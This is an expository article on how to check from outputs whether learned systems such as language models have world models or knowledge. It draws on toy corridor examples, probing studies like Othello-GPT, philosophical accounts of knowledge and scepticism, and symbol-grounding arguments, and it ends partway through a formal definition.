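# Verifying what learned systems know about the world from their outputs

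## What is being verified, and why fluent output is weak evidence

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Examples include chatbots and many programs that play board games or steer robots. These systems often speak or act as if they knew about the world. For example, a chatbot gives directions from a station to a museum, and a robot reaches around a box for the cup behind it. Verifying such knowledge from outputs means checking whether the system has anything that corresponds to this apparent knowledge, using only what an outsider can observe, such as words, predictions, probabilities, moves and actions.

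Researchers have long disagreed about the answer. Melanie Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, describes a 2022 survey in which specialists in language processing split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, attribute part of the disagreement to researchers using "reasoning" and "understanding" in different ways. Researchers also bring unstated assumptions about meaning and representation, which determine what they accept as evidence.

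### How a sequence model learns

Much of the debate concerns sequence models, which take a series of items and predict the next one. In a language model the items are tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The model itself is a neural network: layers of simple arithmetic units, joined by connections whose strengths, the weights, training can adjust. During training the network receives the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary,

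$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1}).$$

An algorithm compares this prediction with the token that came next and shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. Developers repeat the step across enormous amounts of text. To write, the finished model picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs again on the longer sequence.

This first stage yields a program that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training, which uses sample conversations and human rankings of alternative answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes how developers use the rankings to train a separate reward model, then use its scores to push the language model towards answers that people would rank highly.

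An outsider can always see the text a model produces, and some providers also release the model's probabilities. Otherwise, a tester can estimate them by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, although settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, distort the counts. For a system that acts, testers study its policy, the rule it uses to pick an action given its situation and goal.

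### States and transitions

A state is everything about a situation that matters for what can happen next. A transition is a change from one state to another after an action.

A walker starts in room 1 of a corridor of five rooms in a row and moves left (L) or right (R), one room at a time. Room 1 allows only R, room 5 only L, and rooms 2, 3 and 4 allow both. The state is the room number. The sequence R ends in room 2, and so does RRL, which goes to room 3 and back, so exactly the same moves can follow either sequence. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies worlds of this type, which have a finite number of states and a fixed rule for where each move leads.

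Suppose a sequence model trains on records of random walks, written as strings of Ls and Rs that never mention the rooms. After RRLL the walker is back in room 1, so the correct prediction is R with probability 1. After R or RRL, L and R each have probability one half. Because three of the rooms allow the same moves, checking only the model's predictions of the next move cannot show whether it distinguishes those rooms.

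A state can also differ from what an observer sees. If the walker sees only which doors are open, rooms 2, 3 and 4 look identical, and only the history of moves shows which one the walker is in. Zhu (2026) gives the general form in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*. Within a fixed environment, the next state follows a distribution $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the present state and $a_t$ the action, and the agent receives an observation that depends on the state and may reveal only part of it. In the plain corridor, every transition has probability 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, where one in ten attempts to move right fails, R from room 2 would lead to room 3 with probability 0.9.

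### Why fluency counts for so little

When a human expert explains why a solution works, listeners usually infer that the expert understands the causes involved. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) examines this inference when the explanation comes from a language model. The inference is fairly safe for people, since few can explain something well without some understanding of it. But a language model has been trained on a vast number of explanations written by people, so it may be able to produce a good one without that understanding.

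*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the gap between defining a concept and using it. Seven language models had to define 32 concepts and then perform tasks that required them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but even when the definition was right, their performance fell sharply on the tasks in every domain studied. The models, which included GPT-4o, date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the gap may well be different now. There is still reason for caution about correct definitions, because using a concept requires outputs other than its definition.

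Human judges are a poor safeguard against fluent errors. Across three rounds of evaluation, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people became worse at recognising chatbots' errors as the answers grew more plausible and fluent. This also matters for post-training, which relies on human rankings, because raters who miss a fluent error may reward it.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) draws a stronger conclusion, that a language model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones and never true from false. It uses the word "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausibility replaces the evaluation of truth. This fairly describes the first training stage, but it is premature as a conclusion about the trained system. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the mistake of treating the objective that shaped a system as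 a full account of what the system does. In the corridor, a model that kept count of its position would predict correctly at both ends, so training on next moves can favour position-keeping even though rooms are not part of the objective.

Memorisation is the other reason to doubt fluent output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, since nicknamed Blockhead, that converses perfectly by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Language models do not literally work this way. Millière and Buckner point out that the models store some training passages word for word, but also produce text found nowhere in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. The more serious suspicion is that they succeed on inputs close to their training examples and fail on inputs further away. A right answer to a familiar question is therefore very weak evidence of the ability being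 tested. A wrong answer is ambiguous too, because something unrelated to that ability may have caused it.

### Rival definitions of a world model

Many researchers frame the question as whether the system contains a world model. The phrase has several technical meanings, and *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) warns that papers can report strong progress under one meaning but remain incomparable under another.

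Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a definition that experimenters can apply. Let $w$ be a situation in the world, $\alpha(w)$ the data it gives rise to, and $f_1$ the part of the network that turns those data into internal activity. The network contains a world model if there is a function $g$ such that

$$g(f_1(\alpha(w))) = \varphi(w),$$

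at least approximately, where $\varphi(w)$ is a simplified description of the situation. For the corridor, $w$ is a whole walk, $\alpha(w)$ the string of Ls and Rs, and $\varphi(w)$ the room where the walk ends. Both $g$ and $\varphi$ must be simple. Otherwise $g$ could do all the work itself, and nearly any network would qualify. In practice $g$ is an internal probe: a simple predictor, often linear, that researchers train to read a fact about the world from a system's internal activity.

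Three further conditions exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. The corridor fails this condition because its room number is one plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, a linear function of the string. A linear probe that found the room number inside a network would therefore prove little about the network. Real language has the same problem. Simple statistics about which words occur together already roughly encode some geographical and social facts in linear form, so Li and colleagues want more work before anyone calls the maps of places and dates inside language models learned.

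The second condition, "emergent", requires that no equally simple function can recover the description from the output. The corridor example meets this condition because ideal next-move predictions are identical in three of its rooms. A network trained to output the room would not meet it, since the room could be read directly from its output.

The third condition is that the world model be causal, meaning the network's output depends on it. Their example is a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its developers found a single unit whose activity tracked the reviewer's sentiment. The network wrote negative continuations when they held the unit at zero and positive ones when they held it at one.

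All of this concerns states. Li and colleagues leave the effects of actions to future work, whereas in reinforcement learning, the branch of the field that trains agents through reward, those effects are the main thing. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any estimate $\hat{P}_{ss'}(a)$ of the true transition probabilities that stays within a fixed error:

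$$|\hat{P}_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)| \le \epsilon.$$

Here $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. A system can satisfy one definition without satisfying the other. A list of the corridor's eight possible transitions is a perfect world model under the second definition, though it doesn't record where the walker is now. A device that always displays the current room satisfies the first definition but may be unable to predict where R would lead.

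*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) describes a similar divide between models for understanding, which compress observations into a stable account of the present situation, and models for predicting, which people judge by the futures they generate. The team puts understanding first, arguing that a video generator can produce realistic futures and still lose track of hidden states and causes.

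A definition can also be so broad that nothing fails it. *From Tokens to States* (2026) defines the state as the text so far, the action as choosing the next token, and the transition as appending it. Every language model that writes token by token is then a world model. This definition is formally sound, but it treats R and RRL as different states and leaves out the room, so a tester has nothing to check. For verification, the useful definition of a world model is something in a system that represents the states of a domain and how they change, and that the system uses.

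### Four claims of rising strength

People who say that a system "understands" some domain may be making any of four claims.

| Claim | In the corridor | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives right answers | It predicts only legal moves | Correct outputs on cases absent from the training data |
| It tracks the state | It treats R and RRL alike, and R and RR differently | Comparisons between histories, or a probe together with an intervention on what the probe reads |
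| It models how states change, including under intervention | It gives the right room after a push that breaks the walker's habit | Predictions or choices that depend on the results of actions, unusual ones included |
| It knows these things | It knows that the walker is in room 2 | The evidence above, and an account of what knowledge is |

Reading a story is an everyday example of state tracking, because the reader has to remember where objects are after characters move them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models* (2026) reports that models that are small by current standards do this better than humans on naturalistic narratives. The paper also notes that in closed domains such as board games, perfect next-token prediction does not imply a perfect internal model.

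The words "including under intervention" matter because a system can predict a process without representing what the moves do. If the walker in the training records always paces the corridor from end to end, repeating RRRRLLLL, a program that counts to eight predicts every record perfectly. If someone then pushes the walker back from room 3 on the way out, the counter no longer tracks the walker's position, while a model of the transitions gives room 2. Zhu similarly distinguishes passive models, which learn regularities from observation alone, from action-conditioned models, which predict how the environment responds to an action.

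More experiments of the same kind cannot establish the fourth claim from the third. Richens and colleagues prove that certain capable agents must carry an accurate model of their environment's transitions, but they say explicitly that the result supports no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Whether such a claim holds depends on which theory of knowledge one accepts.

### Evidence from inside and from outside

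Internal probes seem to offer a more direct route. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move transcripts from the board game Othello. Millière and Buckner recount that researchers could read the board position from the network's activity with linear probes. When they altered the activity to represent a changed square, the network's predictions shifted to moves legal on the altered board. The intervention is essential because a probe alone shows only that information is present. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the model may be unable to access such information when making later predictions.

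Even with interventions, the picture can be partial. Later studies of Othello-GPT found a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure. Probes can also detect something other than what they were meant to detect. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment in which probes for the truth of statements did worse than chance on the negations of those statements. Richens and colleagues add that a probe needs human guidance about what to look for, so it can be unclear whether the world model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

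Li and colleagues nevertheless give priority to a system's internals. They observe that one could write a program that predicts every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. The objection is right about tic-tac-toe, where the table is small enough to write down, but it weakens as sequences get longer. The corridor allows 39,366 different walks of twenty moves and more than 2.3 billion of forty, whereas a system that tracks the state needs to hold only one of five values. If a system of limited size answers correctly on long walks drawn at random, a table of whole walks soon stops being a credible explanation, and the tester can learn this from the outputs alone. The system may still be using other shortcuts, and testers have to design tests to rule out each one.

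Verification often has to rely on outputs. Companies offer many of the strongest models only as a service and keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot probe internal activity. Richens and colleagues point out that the method they derive in proving their theorem still works in this case, because it reconstructs the transition probabilities from an agent's policy alone. The method requires less access than a probe, since anyone who has the weights can compute the policy from them. Size is an obstacle even for those with full access. Li and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone will ever find a complete world model inside ChatGPT, one that fully determines its output. For general-purpose systems, they expect at most local models that operate only in some contexts.

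Richens and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of working from outputs. An agent may have learned its environment well and still plan badly, and a method based only on its choices can then miss knowledge that a probe would have found.

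## Deciding what would count as knowing an external world

Philosophers have several accounts of knowledge, any of which a tester could apply to a learned system. They have tried these accounts mainly on the older question of whether people know anything about a world beyond their own experience. External-world scepticism is the view that they do not. This view matters to a tester because it is unfair to fail a machine by a standard that every person also fails.

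### The sceptical argument

In 1641 René Descartes asked how he could know that he was not dreaming, or that an evil demon was not deceiving him. Philosophers now usually replace the demon with a brain in a vat: a bodiless brain that a computer stimulates so that its experiences match those of an ordinary person. The argument runs:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
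2. I do not know that I am not a handless brain in a vat.
3. Therefore, I do not know that I have hands.

With $h$ for "I have hands", $b$ for "I am a handless brain in a vat" and $K$ for "I know that", this is

$$K(h) \rightarrow K(\neg b), \qquad \neg K(\neg b), \qquad \text{therefore } \neg K(h).$$

The conclusion follows if both premises are true. Alspector-Kelly points out in *Epistemic Closure* that almost any claim about the external world could replace the claim about hands, so a sound argument of this form would show that we know almost nothing about the external world.

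The premise about the vat seems right because a brain in a vat would have the same experiences as someone with hands, and would feel just as sure of having hands. The premise that links hands to vats is an instance of a principle called closure. In Alspector-Kelly's version, if someone knows P, and believes Q because P implies it, then that person knows Q. The word "because" is needed, since a person can know the axioms of arithmetic without knowing that some theorem follows from them. With that condition, closure is hard to deny, because it seems only to describe how people extend their knowledge by reasoning.

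### Moore's proof and the demand for certainty

In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) held up his hands, said "Here is one hand" and "and here is another", and concluded that external things exist. He thought a good proof needed premises that differ from the conclusion, that the speaker knows to be true, and that entail the conclusion, and he believed his proof met all three conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* describes how an opponent of scepticism can similarly use closure to argue that people know they are not brains in vats because they know they have hands.

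Few readers find this satisfying. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected to Moore's use of the words "I know", but the trouble also shows up in simple arithmetic. Fred Dretske, another philosopher, imagined a visitor looking at a zebra in a zoo. The animal might be a mule that the keepers have disguised. Suppose that, before looking, the visitor gives a probability of 0.90 to a zebra, 0.01 to a disguised mule and 0.09 to some animal that looks quite different. Seeing stripes eliminates the last possibility, and so

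$$P(\text{zebra} \mid \text{stripes}) = \frac{0.90}{0.91} \approx 0.989, \qquad P(\text{mule} \mid \text{stripes}) = \frac{0.01}{0.91} \approx 0.011.$$

When a zoo visitor sees stripes, it becomes more likely that the animal is a zebra, but also slightly more likely that it is a mule disguised as one. If the visitor is entitled to rule out the mule, it must be for some other reason, such as knowing that reputable zoos do not disguise their animals. Moore's seeming to see his hands has the same weakness as evidence, because a brain in a vat would also seem to see hands.

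The odds of zebra against mule are 90 to 1 both before and after the visitor looks. Testers face the same problem. If a system would give the same right answer whether it had memorised it or worked it out, that answer doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. A useful test has to include cases where memorising and working out the answer would produce different outputs. Moore does have a point, however, because anyone who marks answers relies on knowing the right ones. A tester who doubts that hands exist cannot mark a question about them.

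Some philosophers respond to the zebra case by requiring the visitor to have independent grounds for ruling out a mule before they can know that the animal is a zebra. Alspector-Kelly shows that if those grounds could mislead, the visitor needs further grounds for thinking that they don't, and so on, until the series reaches grounds that cannot mislead. Hardly any belief has such grounds. Infallibilism is the view that knowledge requires them, and under it no test could show that a system knows the world, because the system's next answer may be wrong however many it has already got right. The same is true of a student taking an exam, so an infallibilist who denies that machines know the world must also deny that people do.

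### Reliability without proof

Philosophers used to define knowledge as justified true belief. In 1963 Edmund Gettier showed that this was not enough, because a justified belief can be true by luck. Someone who reads the time from a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief but doesn't know the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) describes Alvin Goldman's influential 1979 proposal that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman left the required proportion vague, but it can be less than 1 and must be well above one half. His criterion covers perception, memory and careful reasoning, but not guesswork or wishful thinking.

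According to reliabilism, if a person's senses are in fact reliable, that person can know they have hands without first proving that their senses are reliable. In a related 1976 proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, Goldman held that perceptual knowledge requires the ability to distinguish the truth only from relevant alternatives, and that remote possibilities, such as being a brain in a vat, don't count. Nobody has shown that the senses are reliable, but the sceptic set out to show that people lack knowledge, and on this view the mere possibility of being a brain in a vat doesn't show that.

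Reliabilism faces two well-known counterexamples. In one, Laurence BonJour imagined Norman, a perfectly reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that such a power exists. One day Norman finds himself believing that the President is in New York. His belief comes from a reliable process, yet it seems unjustified. In the other, a demon deceives people throughout their lives. Their perception is unreliable, yet they seem as justified as anyone else, since their experiences are the same. Some reliabilists reply that "reliable" can mean reliable in our world or in the demon's, and that the victims' perception is reliable in the first sense. Norman is the more relevant case for learned systems. A model may have an excellent record that neither its outputs nor its makers can explain, and someone who thinks Norman lacks justification will want more than that record.

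Under reliabilism, a tester measures how often the system is right across different conditions. A system that errs on 5% of questions has a $0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$ probability of answering 59 independent questions without a mistake, so a clean run of 59 is fair evidence of an error rate below 5%. This holds only for the kind of question that the tester drew at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes local reliability, in situations close to the one at hand, from global reliability, across all or many uses of a method. For example, a robot could be locally reliable in a bright kitchen without being globally reliable.

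Reliabilists also face the generality problem. When the robot recognises a cup at dusk, the process it uses can be described as vision, vision in poor light or a method for finding cups, and each of these may have a different success rate. Philosophers have not agreed on a rule for choosing between them. A tester can avoid some of the difficulty by specifying the process and the range of conditions before collecting results.

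### Tracking the facts

A system can also have a high success rate when its answers don't depend on the facts. For example, a program could answer "no" whenever someone asks whether a particular lottery ticket has won. If one ticket in a million wins, the program is right 99.9999% of the time, even though it would also answer "no" for the winning ticket.

Robert Nozick's 1981 tracking account excludes such cases. It requires that the person would not have held the belief if it had been false. Philosophers call this condition sensitivity, and they usually assess it by considering situations where the belief is false but which are otherwise as similar as possible to the actual one. Nozick also required that the person would still hold the belief if it remained true in slightly different circumstances.

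As Alspector-Kelly explains, Nozick used sensitivity to reject closure. If someone with hands had lacked them, the likely reason would have been an accident, and the person would have noticed, so the belief in hands is sensitive. The belief that one is not a brain in a vat is insensitive, because a brain in a vat would still hold it. On this account, people know that they have hands even though they do not know that they are not brains in vats, so the sceptic is wrong to infer from their ignorance about the vat that they do not know they have hands.

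This lets people claim to know that they have hands and then admit that, for all they know, they are handless brains in vats, which sounds absurd. It also creates a logical problem. From $h$ one can infer $h \vee \neg b$, "I have hands or I am not a handless brain in a vat". Since having hands rules out being a handless brain, this statement is logically equivalent to $\neg b$. Nozick accepted that knowledge is preserved when an "or" clause is added to a known statement and when a known statement is replaced by an equivalent one. His account therefore implies that people know $\neg b$ after all, and Alspector-Kelly concludes that it is inconsistent as written.

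The problem lies in Nozick's use of tracking against the sceptic. Testers can use tracking without taking a position on whether we are brains in vats. They change the fact and see whether the answer changes. If a robot reports that the cup is on the table, they move the cup and ask again. They should also leave the cup in place and change something irrelevant, such as the colour of the tablecloth, to check that the report stays the same.

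Two standard examples show where such a test can go wrong. Nozick considered a grandmother who sees that her visiting grandson is well. Had he been ill, her family would have kept him away and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it anyway. Nozick replied that the comparison must keep the method of forming the belief fixed, and the grandmother had used her eyes. Similarly, a tester who moves the cup and also tells the robot where it is is no longer testing the robot's vision. In the other example, someone leaves a glass with ice cubes on a patio at 95°F (35°C) for four hours and concludes, without looking, that they have melted. This belief seems to be knowledge, even though the person would still have held it if someone else had secretly put the glass in a refrigerator. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that a system lacks knowledge when the system had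 no way to learn of the change.

If Lyon had been the capital of France, writers would have said so, and a language model trained on their texts would presumably answer "Lyon". So the answer "Paris" may track the fact through what people wrote. A tester cannot rerun history to check this, although training a small model on altered texts would come close. A tester can much more easily alter a story in the prompt, so that Anna puts the keys on a shelf instead of in a drawer. This tests a narrower ability, which is whether the model tracks the facts of the story.

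Many philosophers now prefer a condition called safety, which requires a belief to be true in all nearby situations where the person holds it. Safety mostly preserves closure. It also allows people to know that they are not in vats, because no nearby situation contains such vats. Alspector-Kelly objects that this belief would be safe however the person came by it, even from an astrologer. Test questions can have the same defect. If the correct answer could not easily have been different, as with whether the Earth orbits the Sun, a system's correct answer is safe however the system produced it.

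### Putnam's brain in a vat

Hilary Putnam tried to refute the vat hypothesis through the meaning of the words that state it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* explains, his argument of 1981 concerns a brain that has spent its whole existence in a vat, with automatic machinery that arose by chance. It depends on a causal constraint on reference: nobody can refer to trees, for instance, without some causal contact with trees or with things in terms of which one could describe them. The lifelong brain has had no such contact with trees, brains or vats. When it uses the word "brain", it refers at most to something like a feature of the program that produces its experiences. A common reconstruction of the argument is short:

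1. If I am a lifelong brain in a vat, my word "brain" does not refer to brains.
2. My word "brain" refers to brains.
3. Therefore, I am not a lifelong brain in a vat.

Critics question whether someone who takes seriously the possibility of being a brain in a vat is entitled to claim that their word "brain" refers to brains. Defenders answer that the claim is trivially true in whatever language one speaks, even if one hasn't identified that language. But if the claim is that trivial, someone could equally say, without relying on any experience of the world, "even if I am a brain in a vat, my word 'brain' refers to brains", which contradicts the argument's opening premise. The encyclopedia therefore favours reading the argument as openly relying on what people already believe about brains and language. This makes the argument easier to defend but less likely to persuade a sceptic who doubts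 those beliefs.

Even a successful version of the argument does not rule out that someone moved a person's brain into a vat last night. After a lifetime of contact with real hands, the person still means the same thing by "I have hands", but the sentence is now false. Putnam and others reply that medical technology cannot yet do this, but a recent move would put that kind of knowledge in doubt. Some philosophers consider this hypothesis as serious a threat as the hypothesis that a person has always been a brain in a vat. Thomas Nagel added that if a lifelong brain in a vat cannot even think the truth about its situation, people may be in an equally bad position without having the concepts to describe it.

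Identical outputs can be about different things if the systems that produced them have different histories. Suppose a robot learned in a real kitchen, and engineers then connected it to a simulator overnight. It reports a cup on the table. A tester who checks the report against the simulator will mark it correct, but on Putnam's view the robot's word "cup" refers to real cups, so the report is false. The tester therefore has to know where the system learned as well as where it is now. There is a separate dispute about whether text alone can provide the contact that Putnam requires.

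### Simulated worlds as real worlds

David Chalmers accepts that people cannot rule out being in a simulation but denies that this threatens their ordinary beliefs. In *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, Chalmers (2003) breaks the hypothesis of a lifelong simulation into simpler ones: that computation underlies physical processes, that beings outside our space and time created the physical world, and that our minds are also outside it but interact with it. None of these would mean that there are no tables. If physicists found computation beneath the level of electrons, people would conclude that tables consist of bits at bottom, much as they once learned that tables consist of atoms. Chalmers argues that these hypotheses, together with the claim that the creators designed the computation as a simulation, amount to the simulation hypothesis, which is therefore a claim about what tables are made of.

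Chalmers rejects a different step of the sceptical argument from the one Nozick rejects. For someone who has always lived in a simulation, the word "hand" refers to a virtual hand, and the person has two of them. Having hands therefore doesn't imply being outside a simulation, so closure does not apply. Chalmers also avoids Putnam's argument by defining "envatted" as having a mind that exchanges inputs and outputs with a simulated world, a general description that even a lifelong inhabitant could apply truly.

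To the objection that a simulated storm is not a storm, Chalmers replies that a simulation of the whole physical world must contain something that corresponds to each particle and changes as the particle would. He argues that such a computation could underlie a physical world, even if its builders meant it as a simulation. It must also cause the inhabitants' experiences in the right way. Which beliefs are true depends on the details. Someone connected to a simulation only yesterday has true beliefs about the past but false ones about the present, and the reverse holds for someone created yesterday with a full set of memories. If experiences arise by pure chance and nothing causes them, most beliefs about the external world are false.

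In *The Simulation Hypothesis*, Chalmers answers three critics of his book *Reality+*, where he developed these ideas. One of them, Terry Horgan, holds that people are directly acquainted with spatial properties such as distance, and that objects in a simulation do not have those properties, so most of a simulated person's beliefs are false. Chalmers replies by comparing space with colour. Apples lack the simple, primitive redness they seem to have, yet people are right to call them red. Similarly, relativity has shown that space differs from how it appears, but some people are still six feet tall.

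Christopher Peacocke attacks the premise behind this reply, that space is whatever plays the role of space. He imagines a world with two spatial dimensions where sounds can "move" in pitch and interact only with sounds of similar pitch. Pitch then plays much of the role of a third dimension without being one. Chalmers answers that if pitch also caused people's experiences of depth, they would conclude that depth was partly made of pitch. He admits that the case is less clear if pitch did not cause those experiences. His view therefore seems to require a link to experience as well as a matching structure, which makes it hard to apply to machines whose experience is in doubt.

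Grace Helton's criticism is that the right structure, even if it is enough for a table to be real, does not guarantee that the figures around someone in a simulation have minds. Chalmers agrees that this is a real problem, though he doubts that many conscious beings are in that position. One shared simulation with a billion conscious inhabitants would hold a thousand times as many conscious beings as a million simulations with one each.

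If Chalmers is right, the fact that a simulator's objects are virtual is no reason to dismiss what an agent learns about them. The simulators in use are far cruder than the ones he describes, but an agent can still be right or wrong about where a virtual cup is. Whether it succeeds with real cups has to be tested separately, on real ones.

### What definitions of knowledge imply for language models

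In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) applied five philosophical definitions of knowledge to language models and surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated each definition from 1 to 5. In the table, "agreed" means 4 or 5, and "disagreed" means 1 or 2.

| Definition | A model knows a true statement if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
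|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | It believes the statement and all its consequences, and nothing that contradicts it | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | It believes the statement, and there is a rationale for the belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | Its store of knowledge includes the statement | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | It believes the statement, and only truthfulness motivates the belief | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
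| Predictive accuracy | It probably gets the statement and its relevant consequences right | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The list omits reliabilism and tracking, and the paper attributes justified true belief to Nozick, who proposed the tracking account. The most popular definition is among the hardest to test, because there is no accepted way to establish that a model's answer comes from truthfulness alone. Fierro and colleagues suggest tracing answers to reliable training data or examining the model's internal workings, neither of which can be done from outputs alone. They note that predictive accuracy, which most of the philosophers rejected, fits current testing practice well.

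Most of the philosophers and most of the computer scientists surveyed accepted that non-human entities can know things. But only 11% of the philosophers and 34% of the computer scientists said that the language models of the time knew anything, while 54% and 31% said that they did not. When asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% and 55% said yes. Models have improved greatly since, so the answers about theory are more useful today.

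Whether a model counts as knowing something can depend on the definition of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, whether platypuses are mammals. It answered yes, and also said that platypuses have fur. It then said that mammals do not lay eggs and that platypuses do. The last two answers imply that platypuses are not mammals, so the model fails the true-belief definition. It passes on predictive accuracy, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is right in most cases. It also passes on justification, because when asked, it correctly explained why platypuses count as mammals despite their unusual features.

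The failure is doubtful, however, because many people who know what a platypus is would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning it as a rule with exceptions. To establish a contradiction, the tester would have to ask whether any mammals lay eggs. The true-belief definition is also too strict for people, since every statement has endless consequences and nobody believes them all. A tester can only check a sample of consequences, and has to decide beforehand which ones someone who knew the fact could reasonably be expected to draw.

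## Deciding whether words learned from text are about things

Each definition in the survey by Fierro and colleagues assumes that when a model calls platypuses mammals, its sentence is about platypuses. A model trained only on text has had no direct contact with them. People can read its sentence as a true statement about an animal, but they can also read a sentence repeated by a parrot that way. If the model's words have no connection of their own to the animal, a correct answer is no evidence of what the model knows about the world. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol or internal state to the thing in the world it is about.

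### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself in a closed room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in notes in Chinese. Searle knows no Chinese, but by following the rules he can match the characters by shape and copy out others in reply, well enough that the people outside believe they are corresponding with a Chinese speaker. Searle argued that a computer likewise handles symbols by their shape, so running a program cannot by itself amount to understanding what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this narrow conclusion, which makes written conversation an inadequate test of understanding, from a broader one that a tester does not need to consider, that minds must result from biological processes.

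According to the "systems reply", the man in the room is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system, rule book included, understands Chinese. According to the "robot reply", the system would understand if it also had cameras and microphones. Searle rejected both. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) recounts that he thought sensors would supply "just more Chinese", because their signals would reach the room as further symbols to match. The paper also points out that the man has advantages over a computer, since he understands the rules, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. His ignorance of Chinese does not prove that the whole system lacks understanding, but the systems reply gives no reason to think that the system has it.

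Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, asked in 1990 how the meaning of symbols could be intrinsic to a system rather than "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) describes his comparison with learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. Each definition leads the learner only to more characters, so people must learn some words another way. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) suggests that they use their senses and bodies to pick out the things the words refer to, and examines how many words they need to learn this way.

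According to Harnad (2025), in *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, a person may need to learn as few as 1,000 words directly from the things they refer to, and can learn the rest from definitions. Someone who has learned "horse" and "horn" from horses and horns can learn "unicorn" from a sentence. The source of the sentence need not understand it, so Harnad accepts that a person can learn new words from a language model. In his view, however, the model itself has no directly learned words to build on.

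### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models through a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and exchange messages by telegraph over an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but is very good at finding statistical patterns. It learns which signals tend to follow which until it can predict how B will answer many of A's messages. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

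The deception works for everyday chat, which follows familiar patterns. A then invents a catapult for coconuts, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus cannot build the catapult or predict how well it would work, because it has no idea what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It may get away with the kind of praise B often sent, and A will read meaning into it. Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus now has nothing useful to send, since it cannot connect the words to bears and sticks and reason about them.

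The story rests on the premise that nobody can learn meaning from form alone. As Millière and Buckner explain, Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions speakers use them to express. A model trained on text receives only form, so if the premise is true, no amount of text will teach it meaning.

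Bender and Koller make both a prediction about outputs and a claim about meaning. The prediction has failed for language models, which by 2023 often gave sensible answers to requests like A's. Their training data contained far more than two islanders' messages, including many texts about bears. This doesn't refute the claim about meaning, because A might still be the only one who connects the advice to the bear. But that claim depends heavily on defining meaning through intentions. Philosophers distinguish linguistic meaning, which a sentence has in a language no matter who says it, from speaker meaning, which is what someone intends by saying it. A model with no intentions could still produce sentences that have linguistic meaning.

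### What a learner can recover from assertions

Bender and Koller also described a learner who reads computer programs but never sees them run. One reply was that programmers often write down what their code should produce. The line `x = 3; assert x == 3` gives a clue about what the first equals sign does. Ordinary sentences can give similar clues, as when "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" equates two descriptions of one animal. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) worked out how much a perfect learner could get from such clues.

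Let $[\![e \mid \kappa]\!]$ be the value of an expression $e$ in a context $\kappa$, meaning the text before and after it. The learner can put questions to an oracle, an idealised source that never makes mistakes:

$$\aleph(e, e' \mid \kappa) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } [\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

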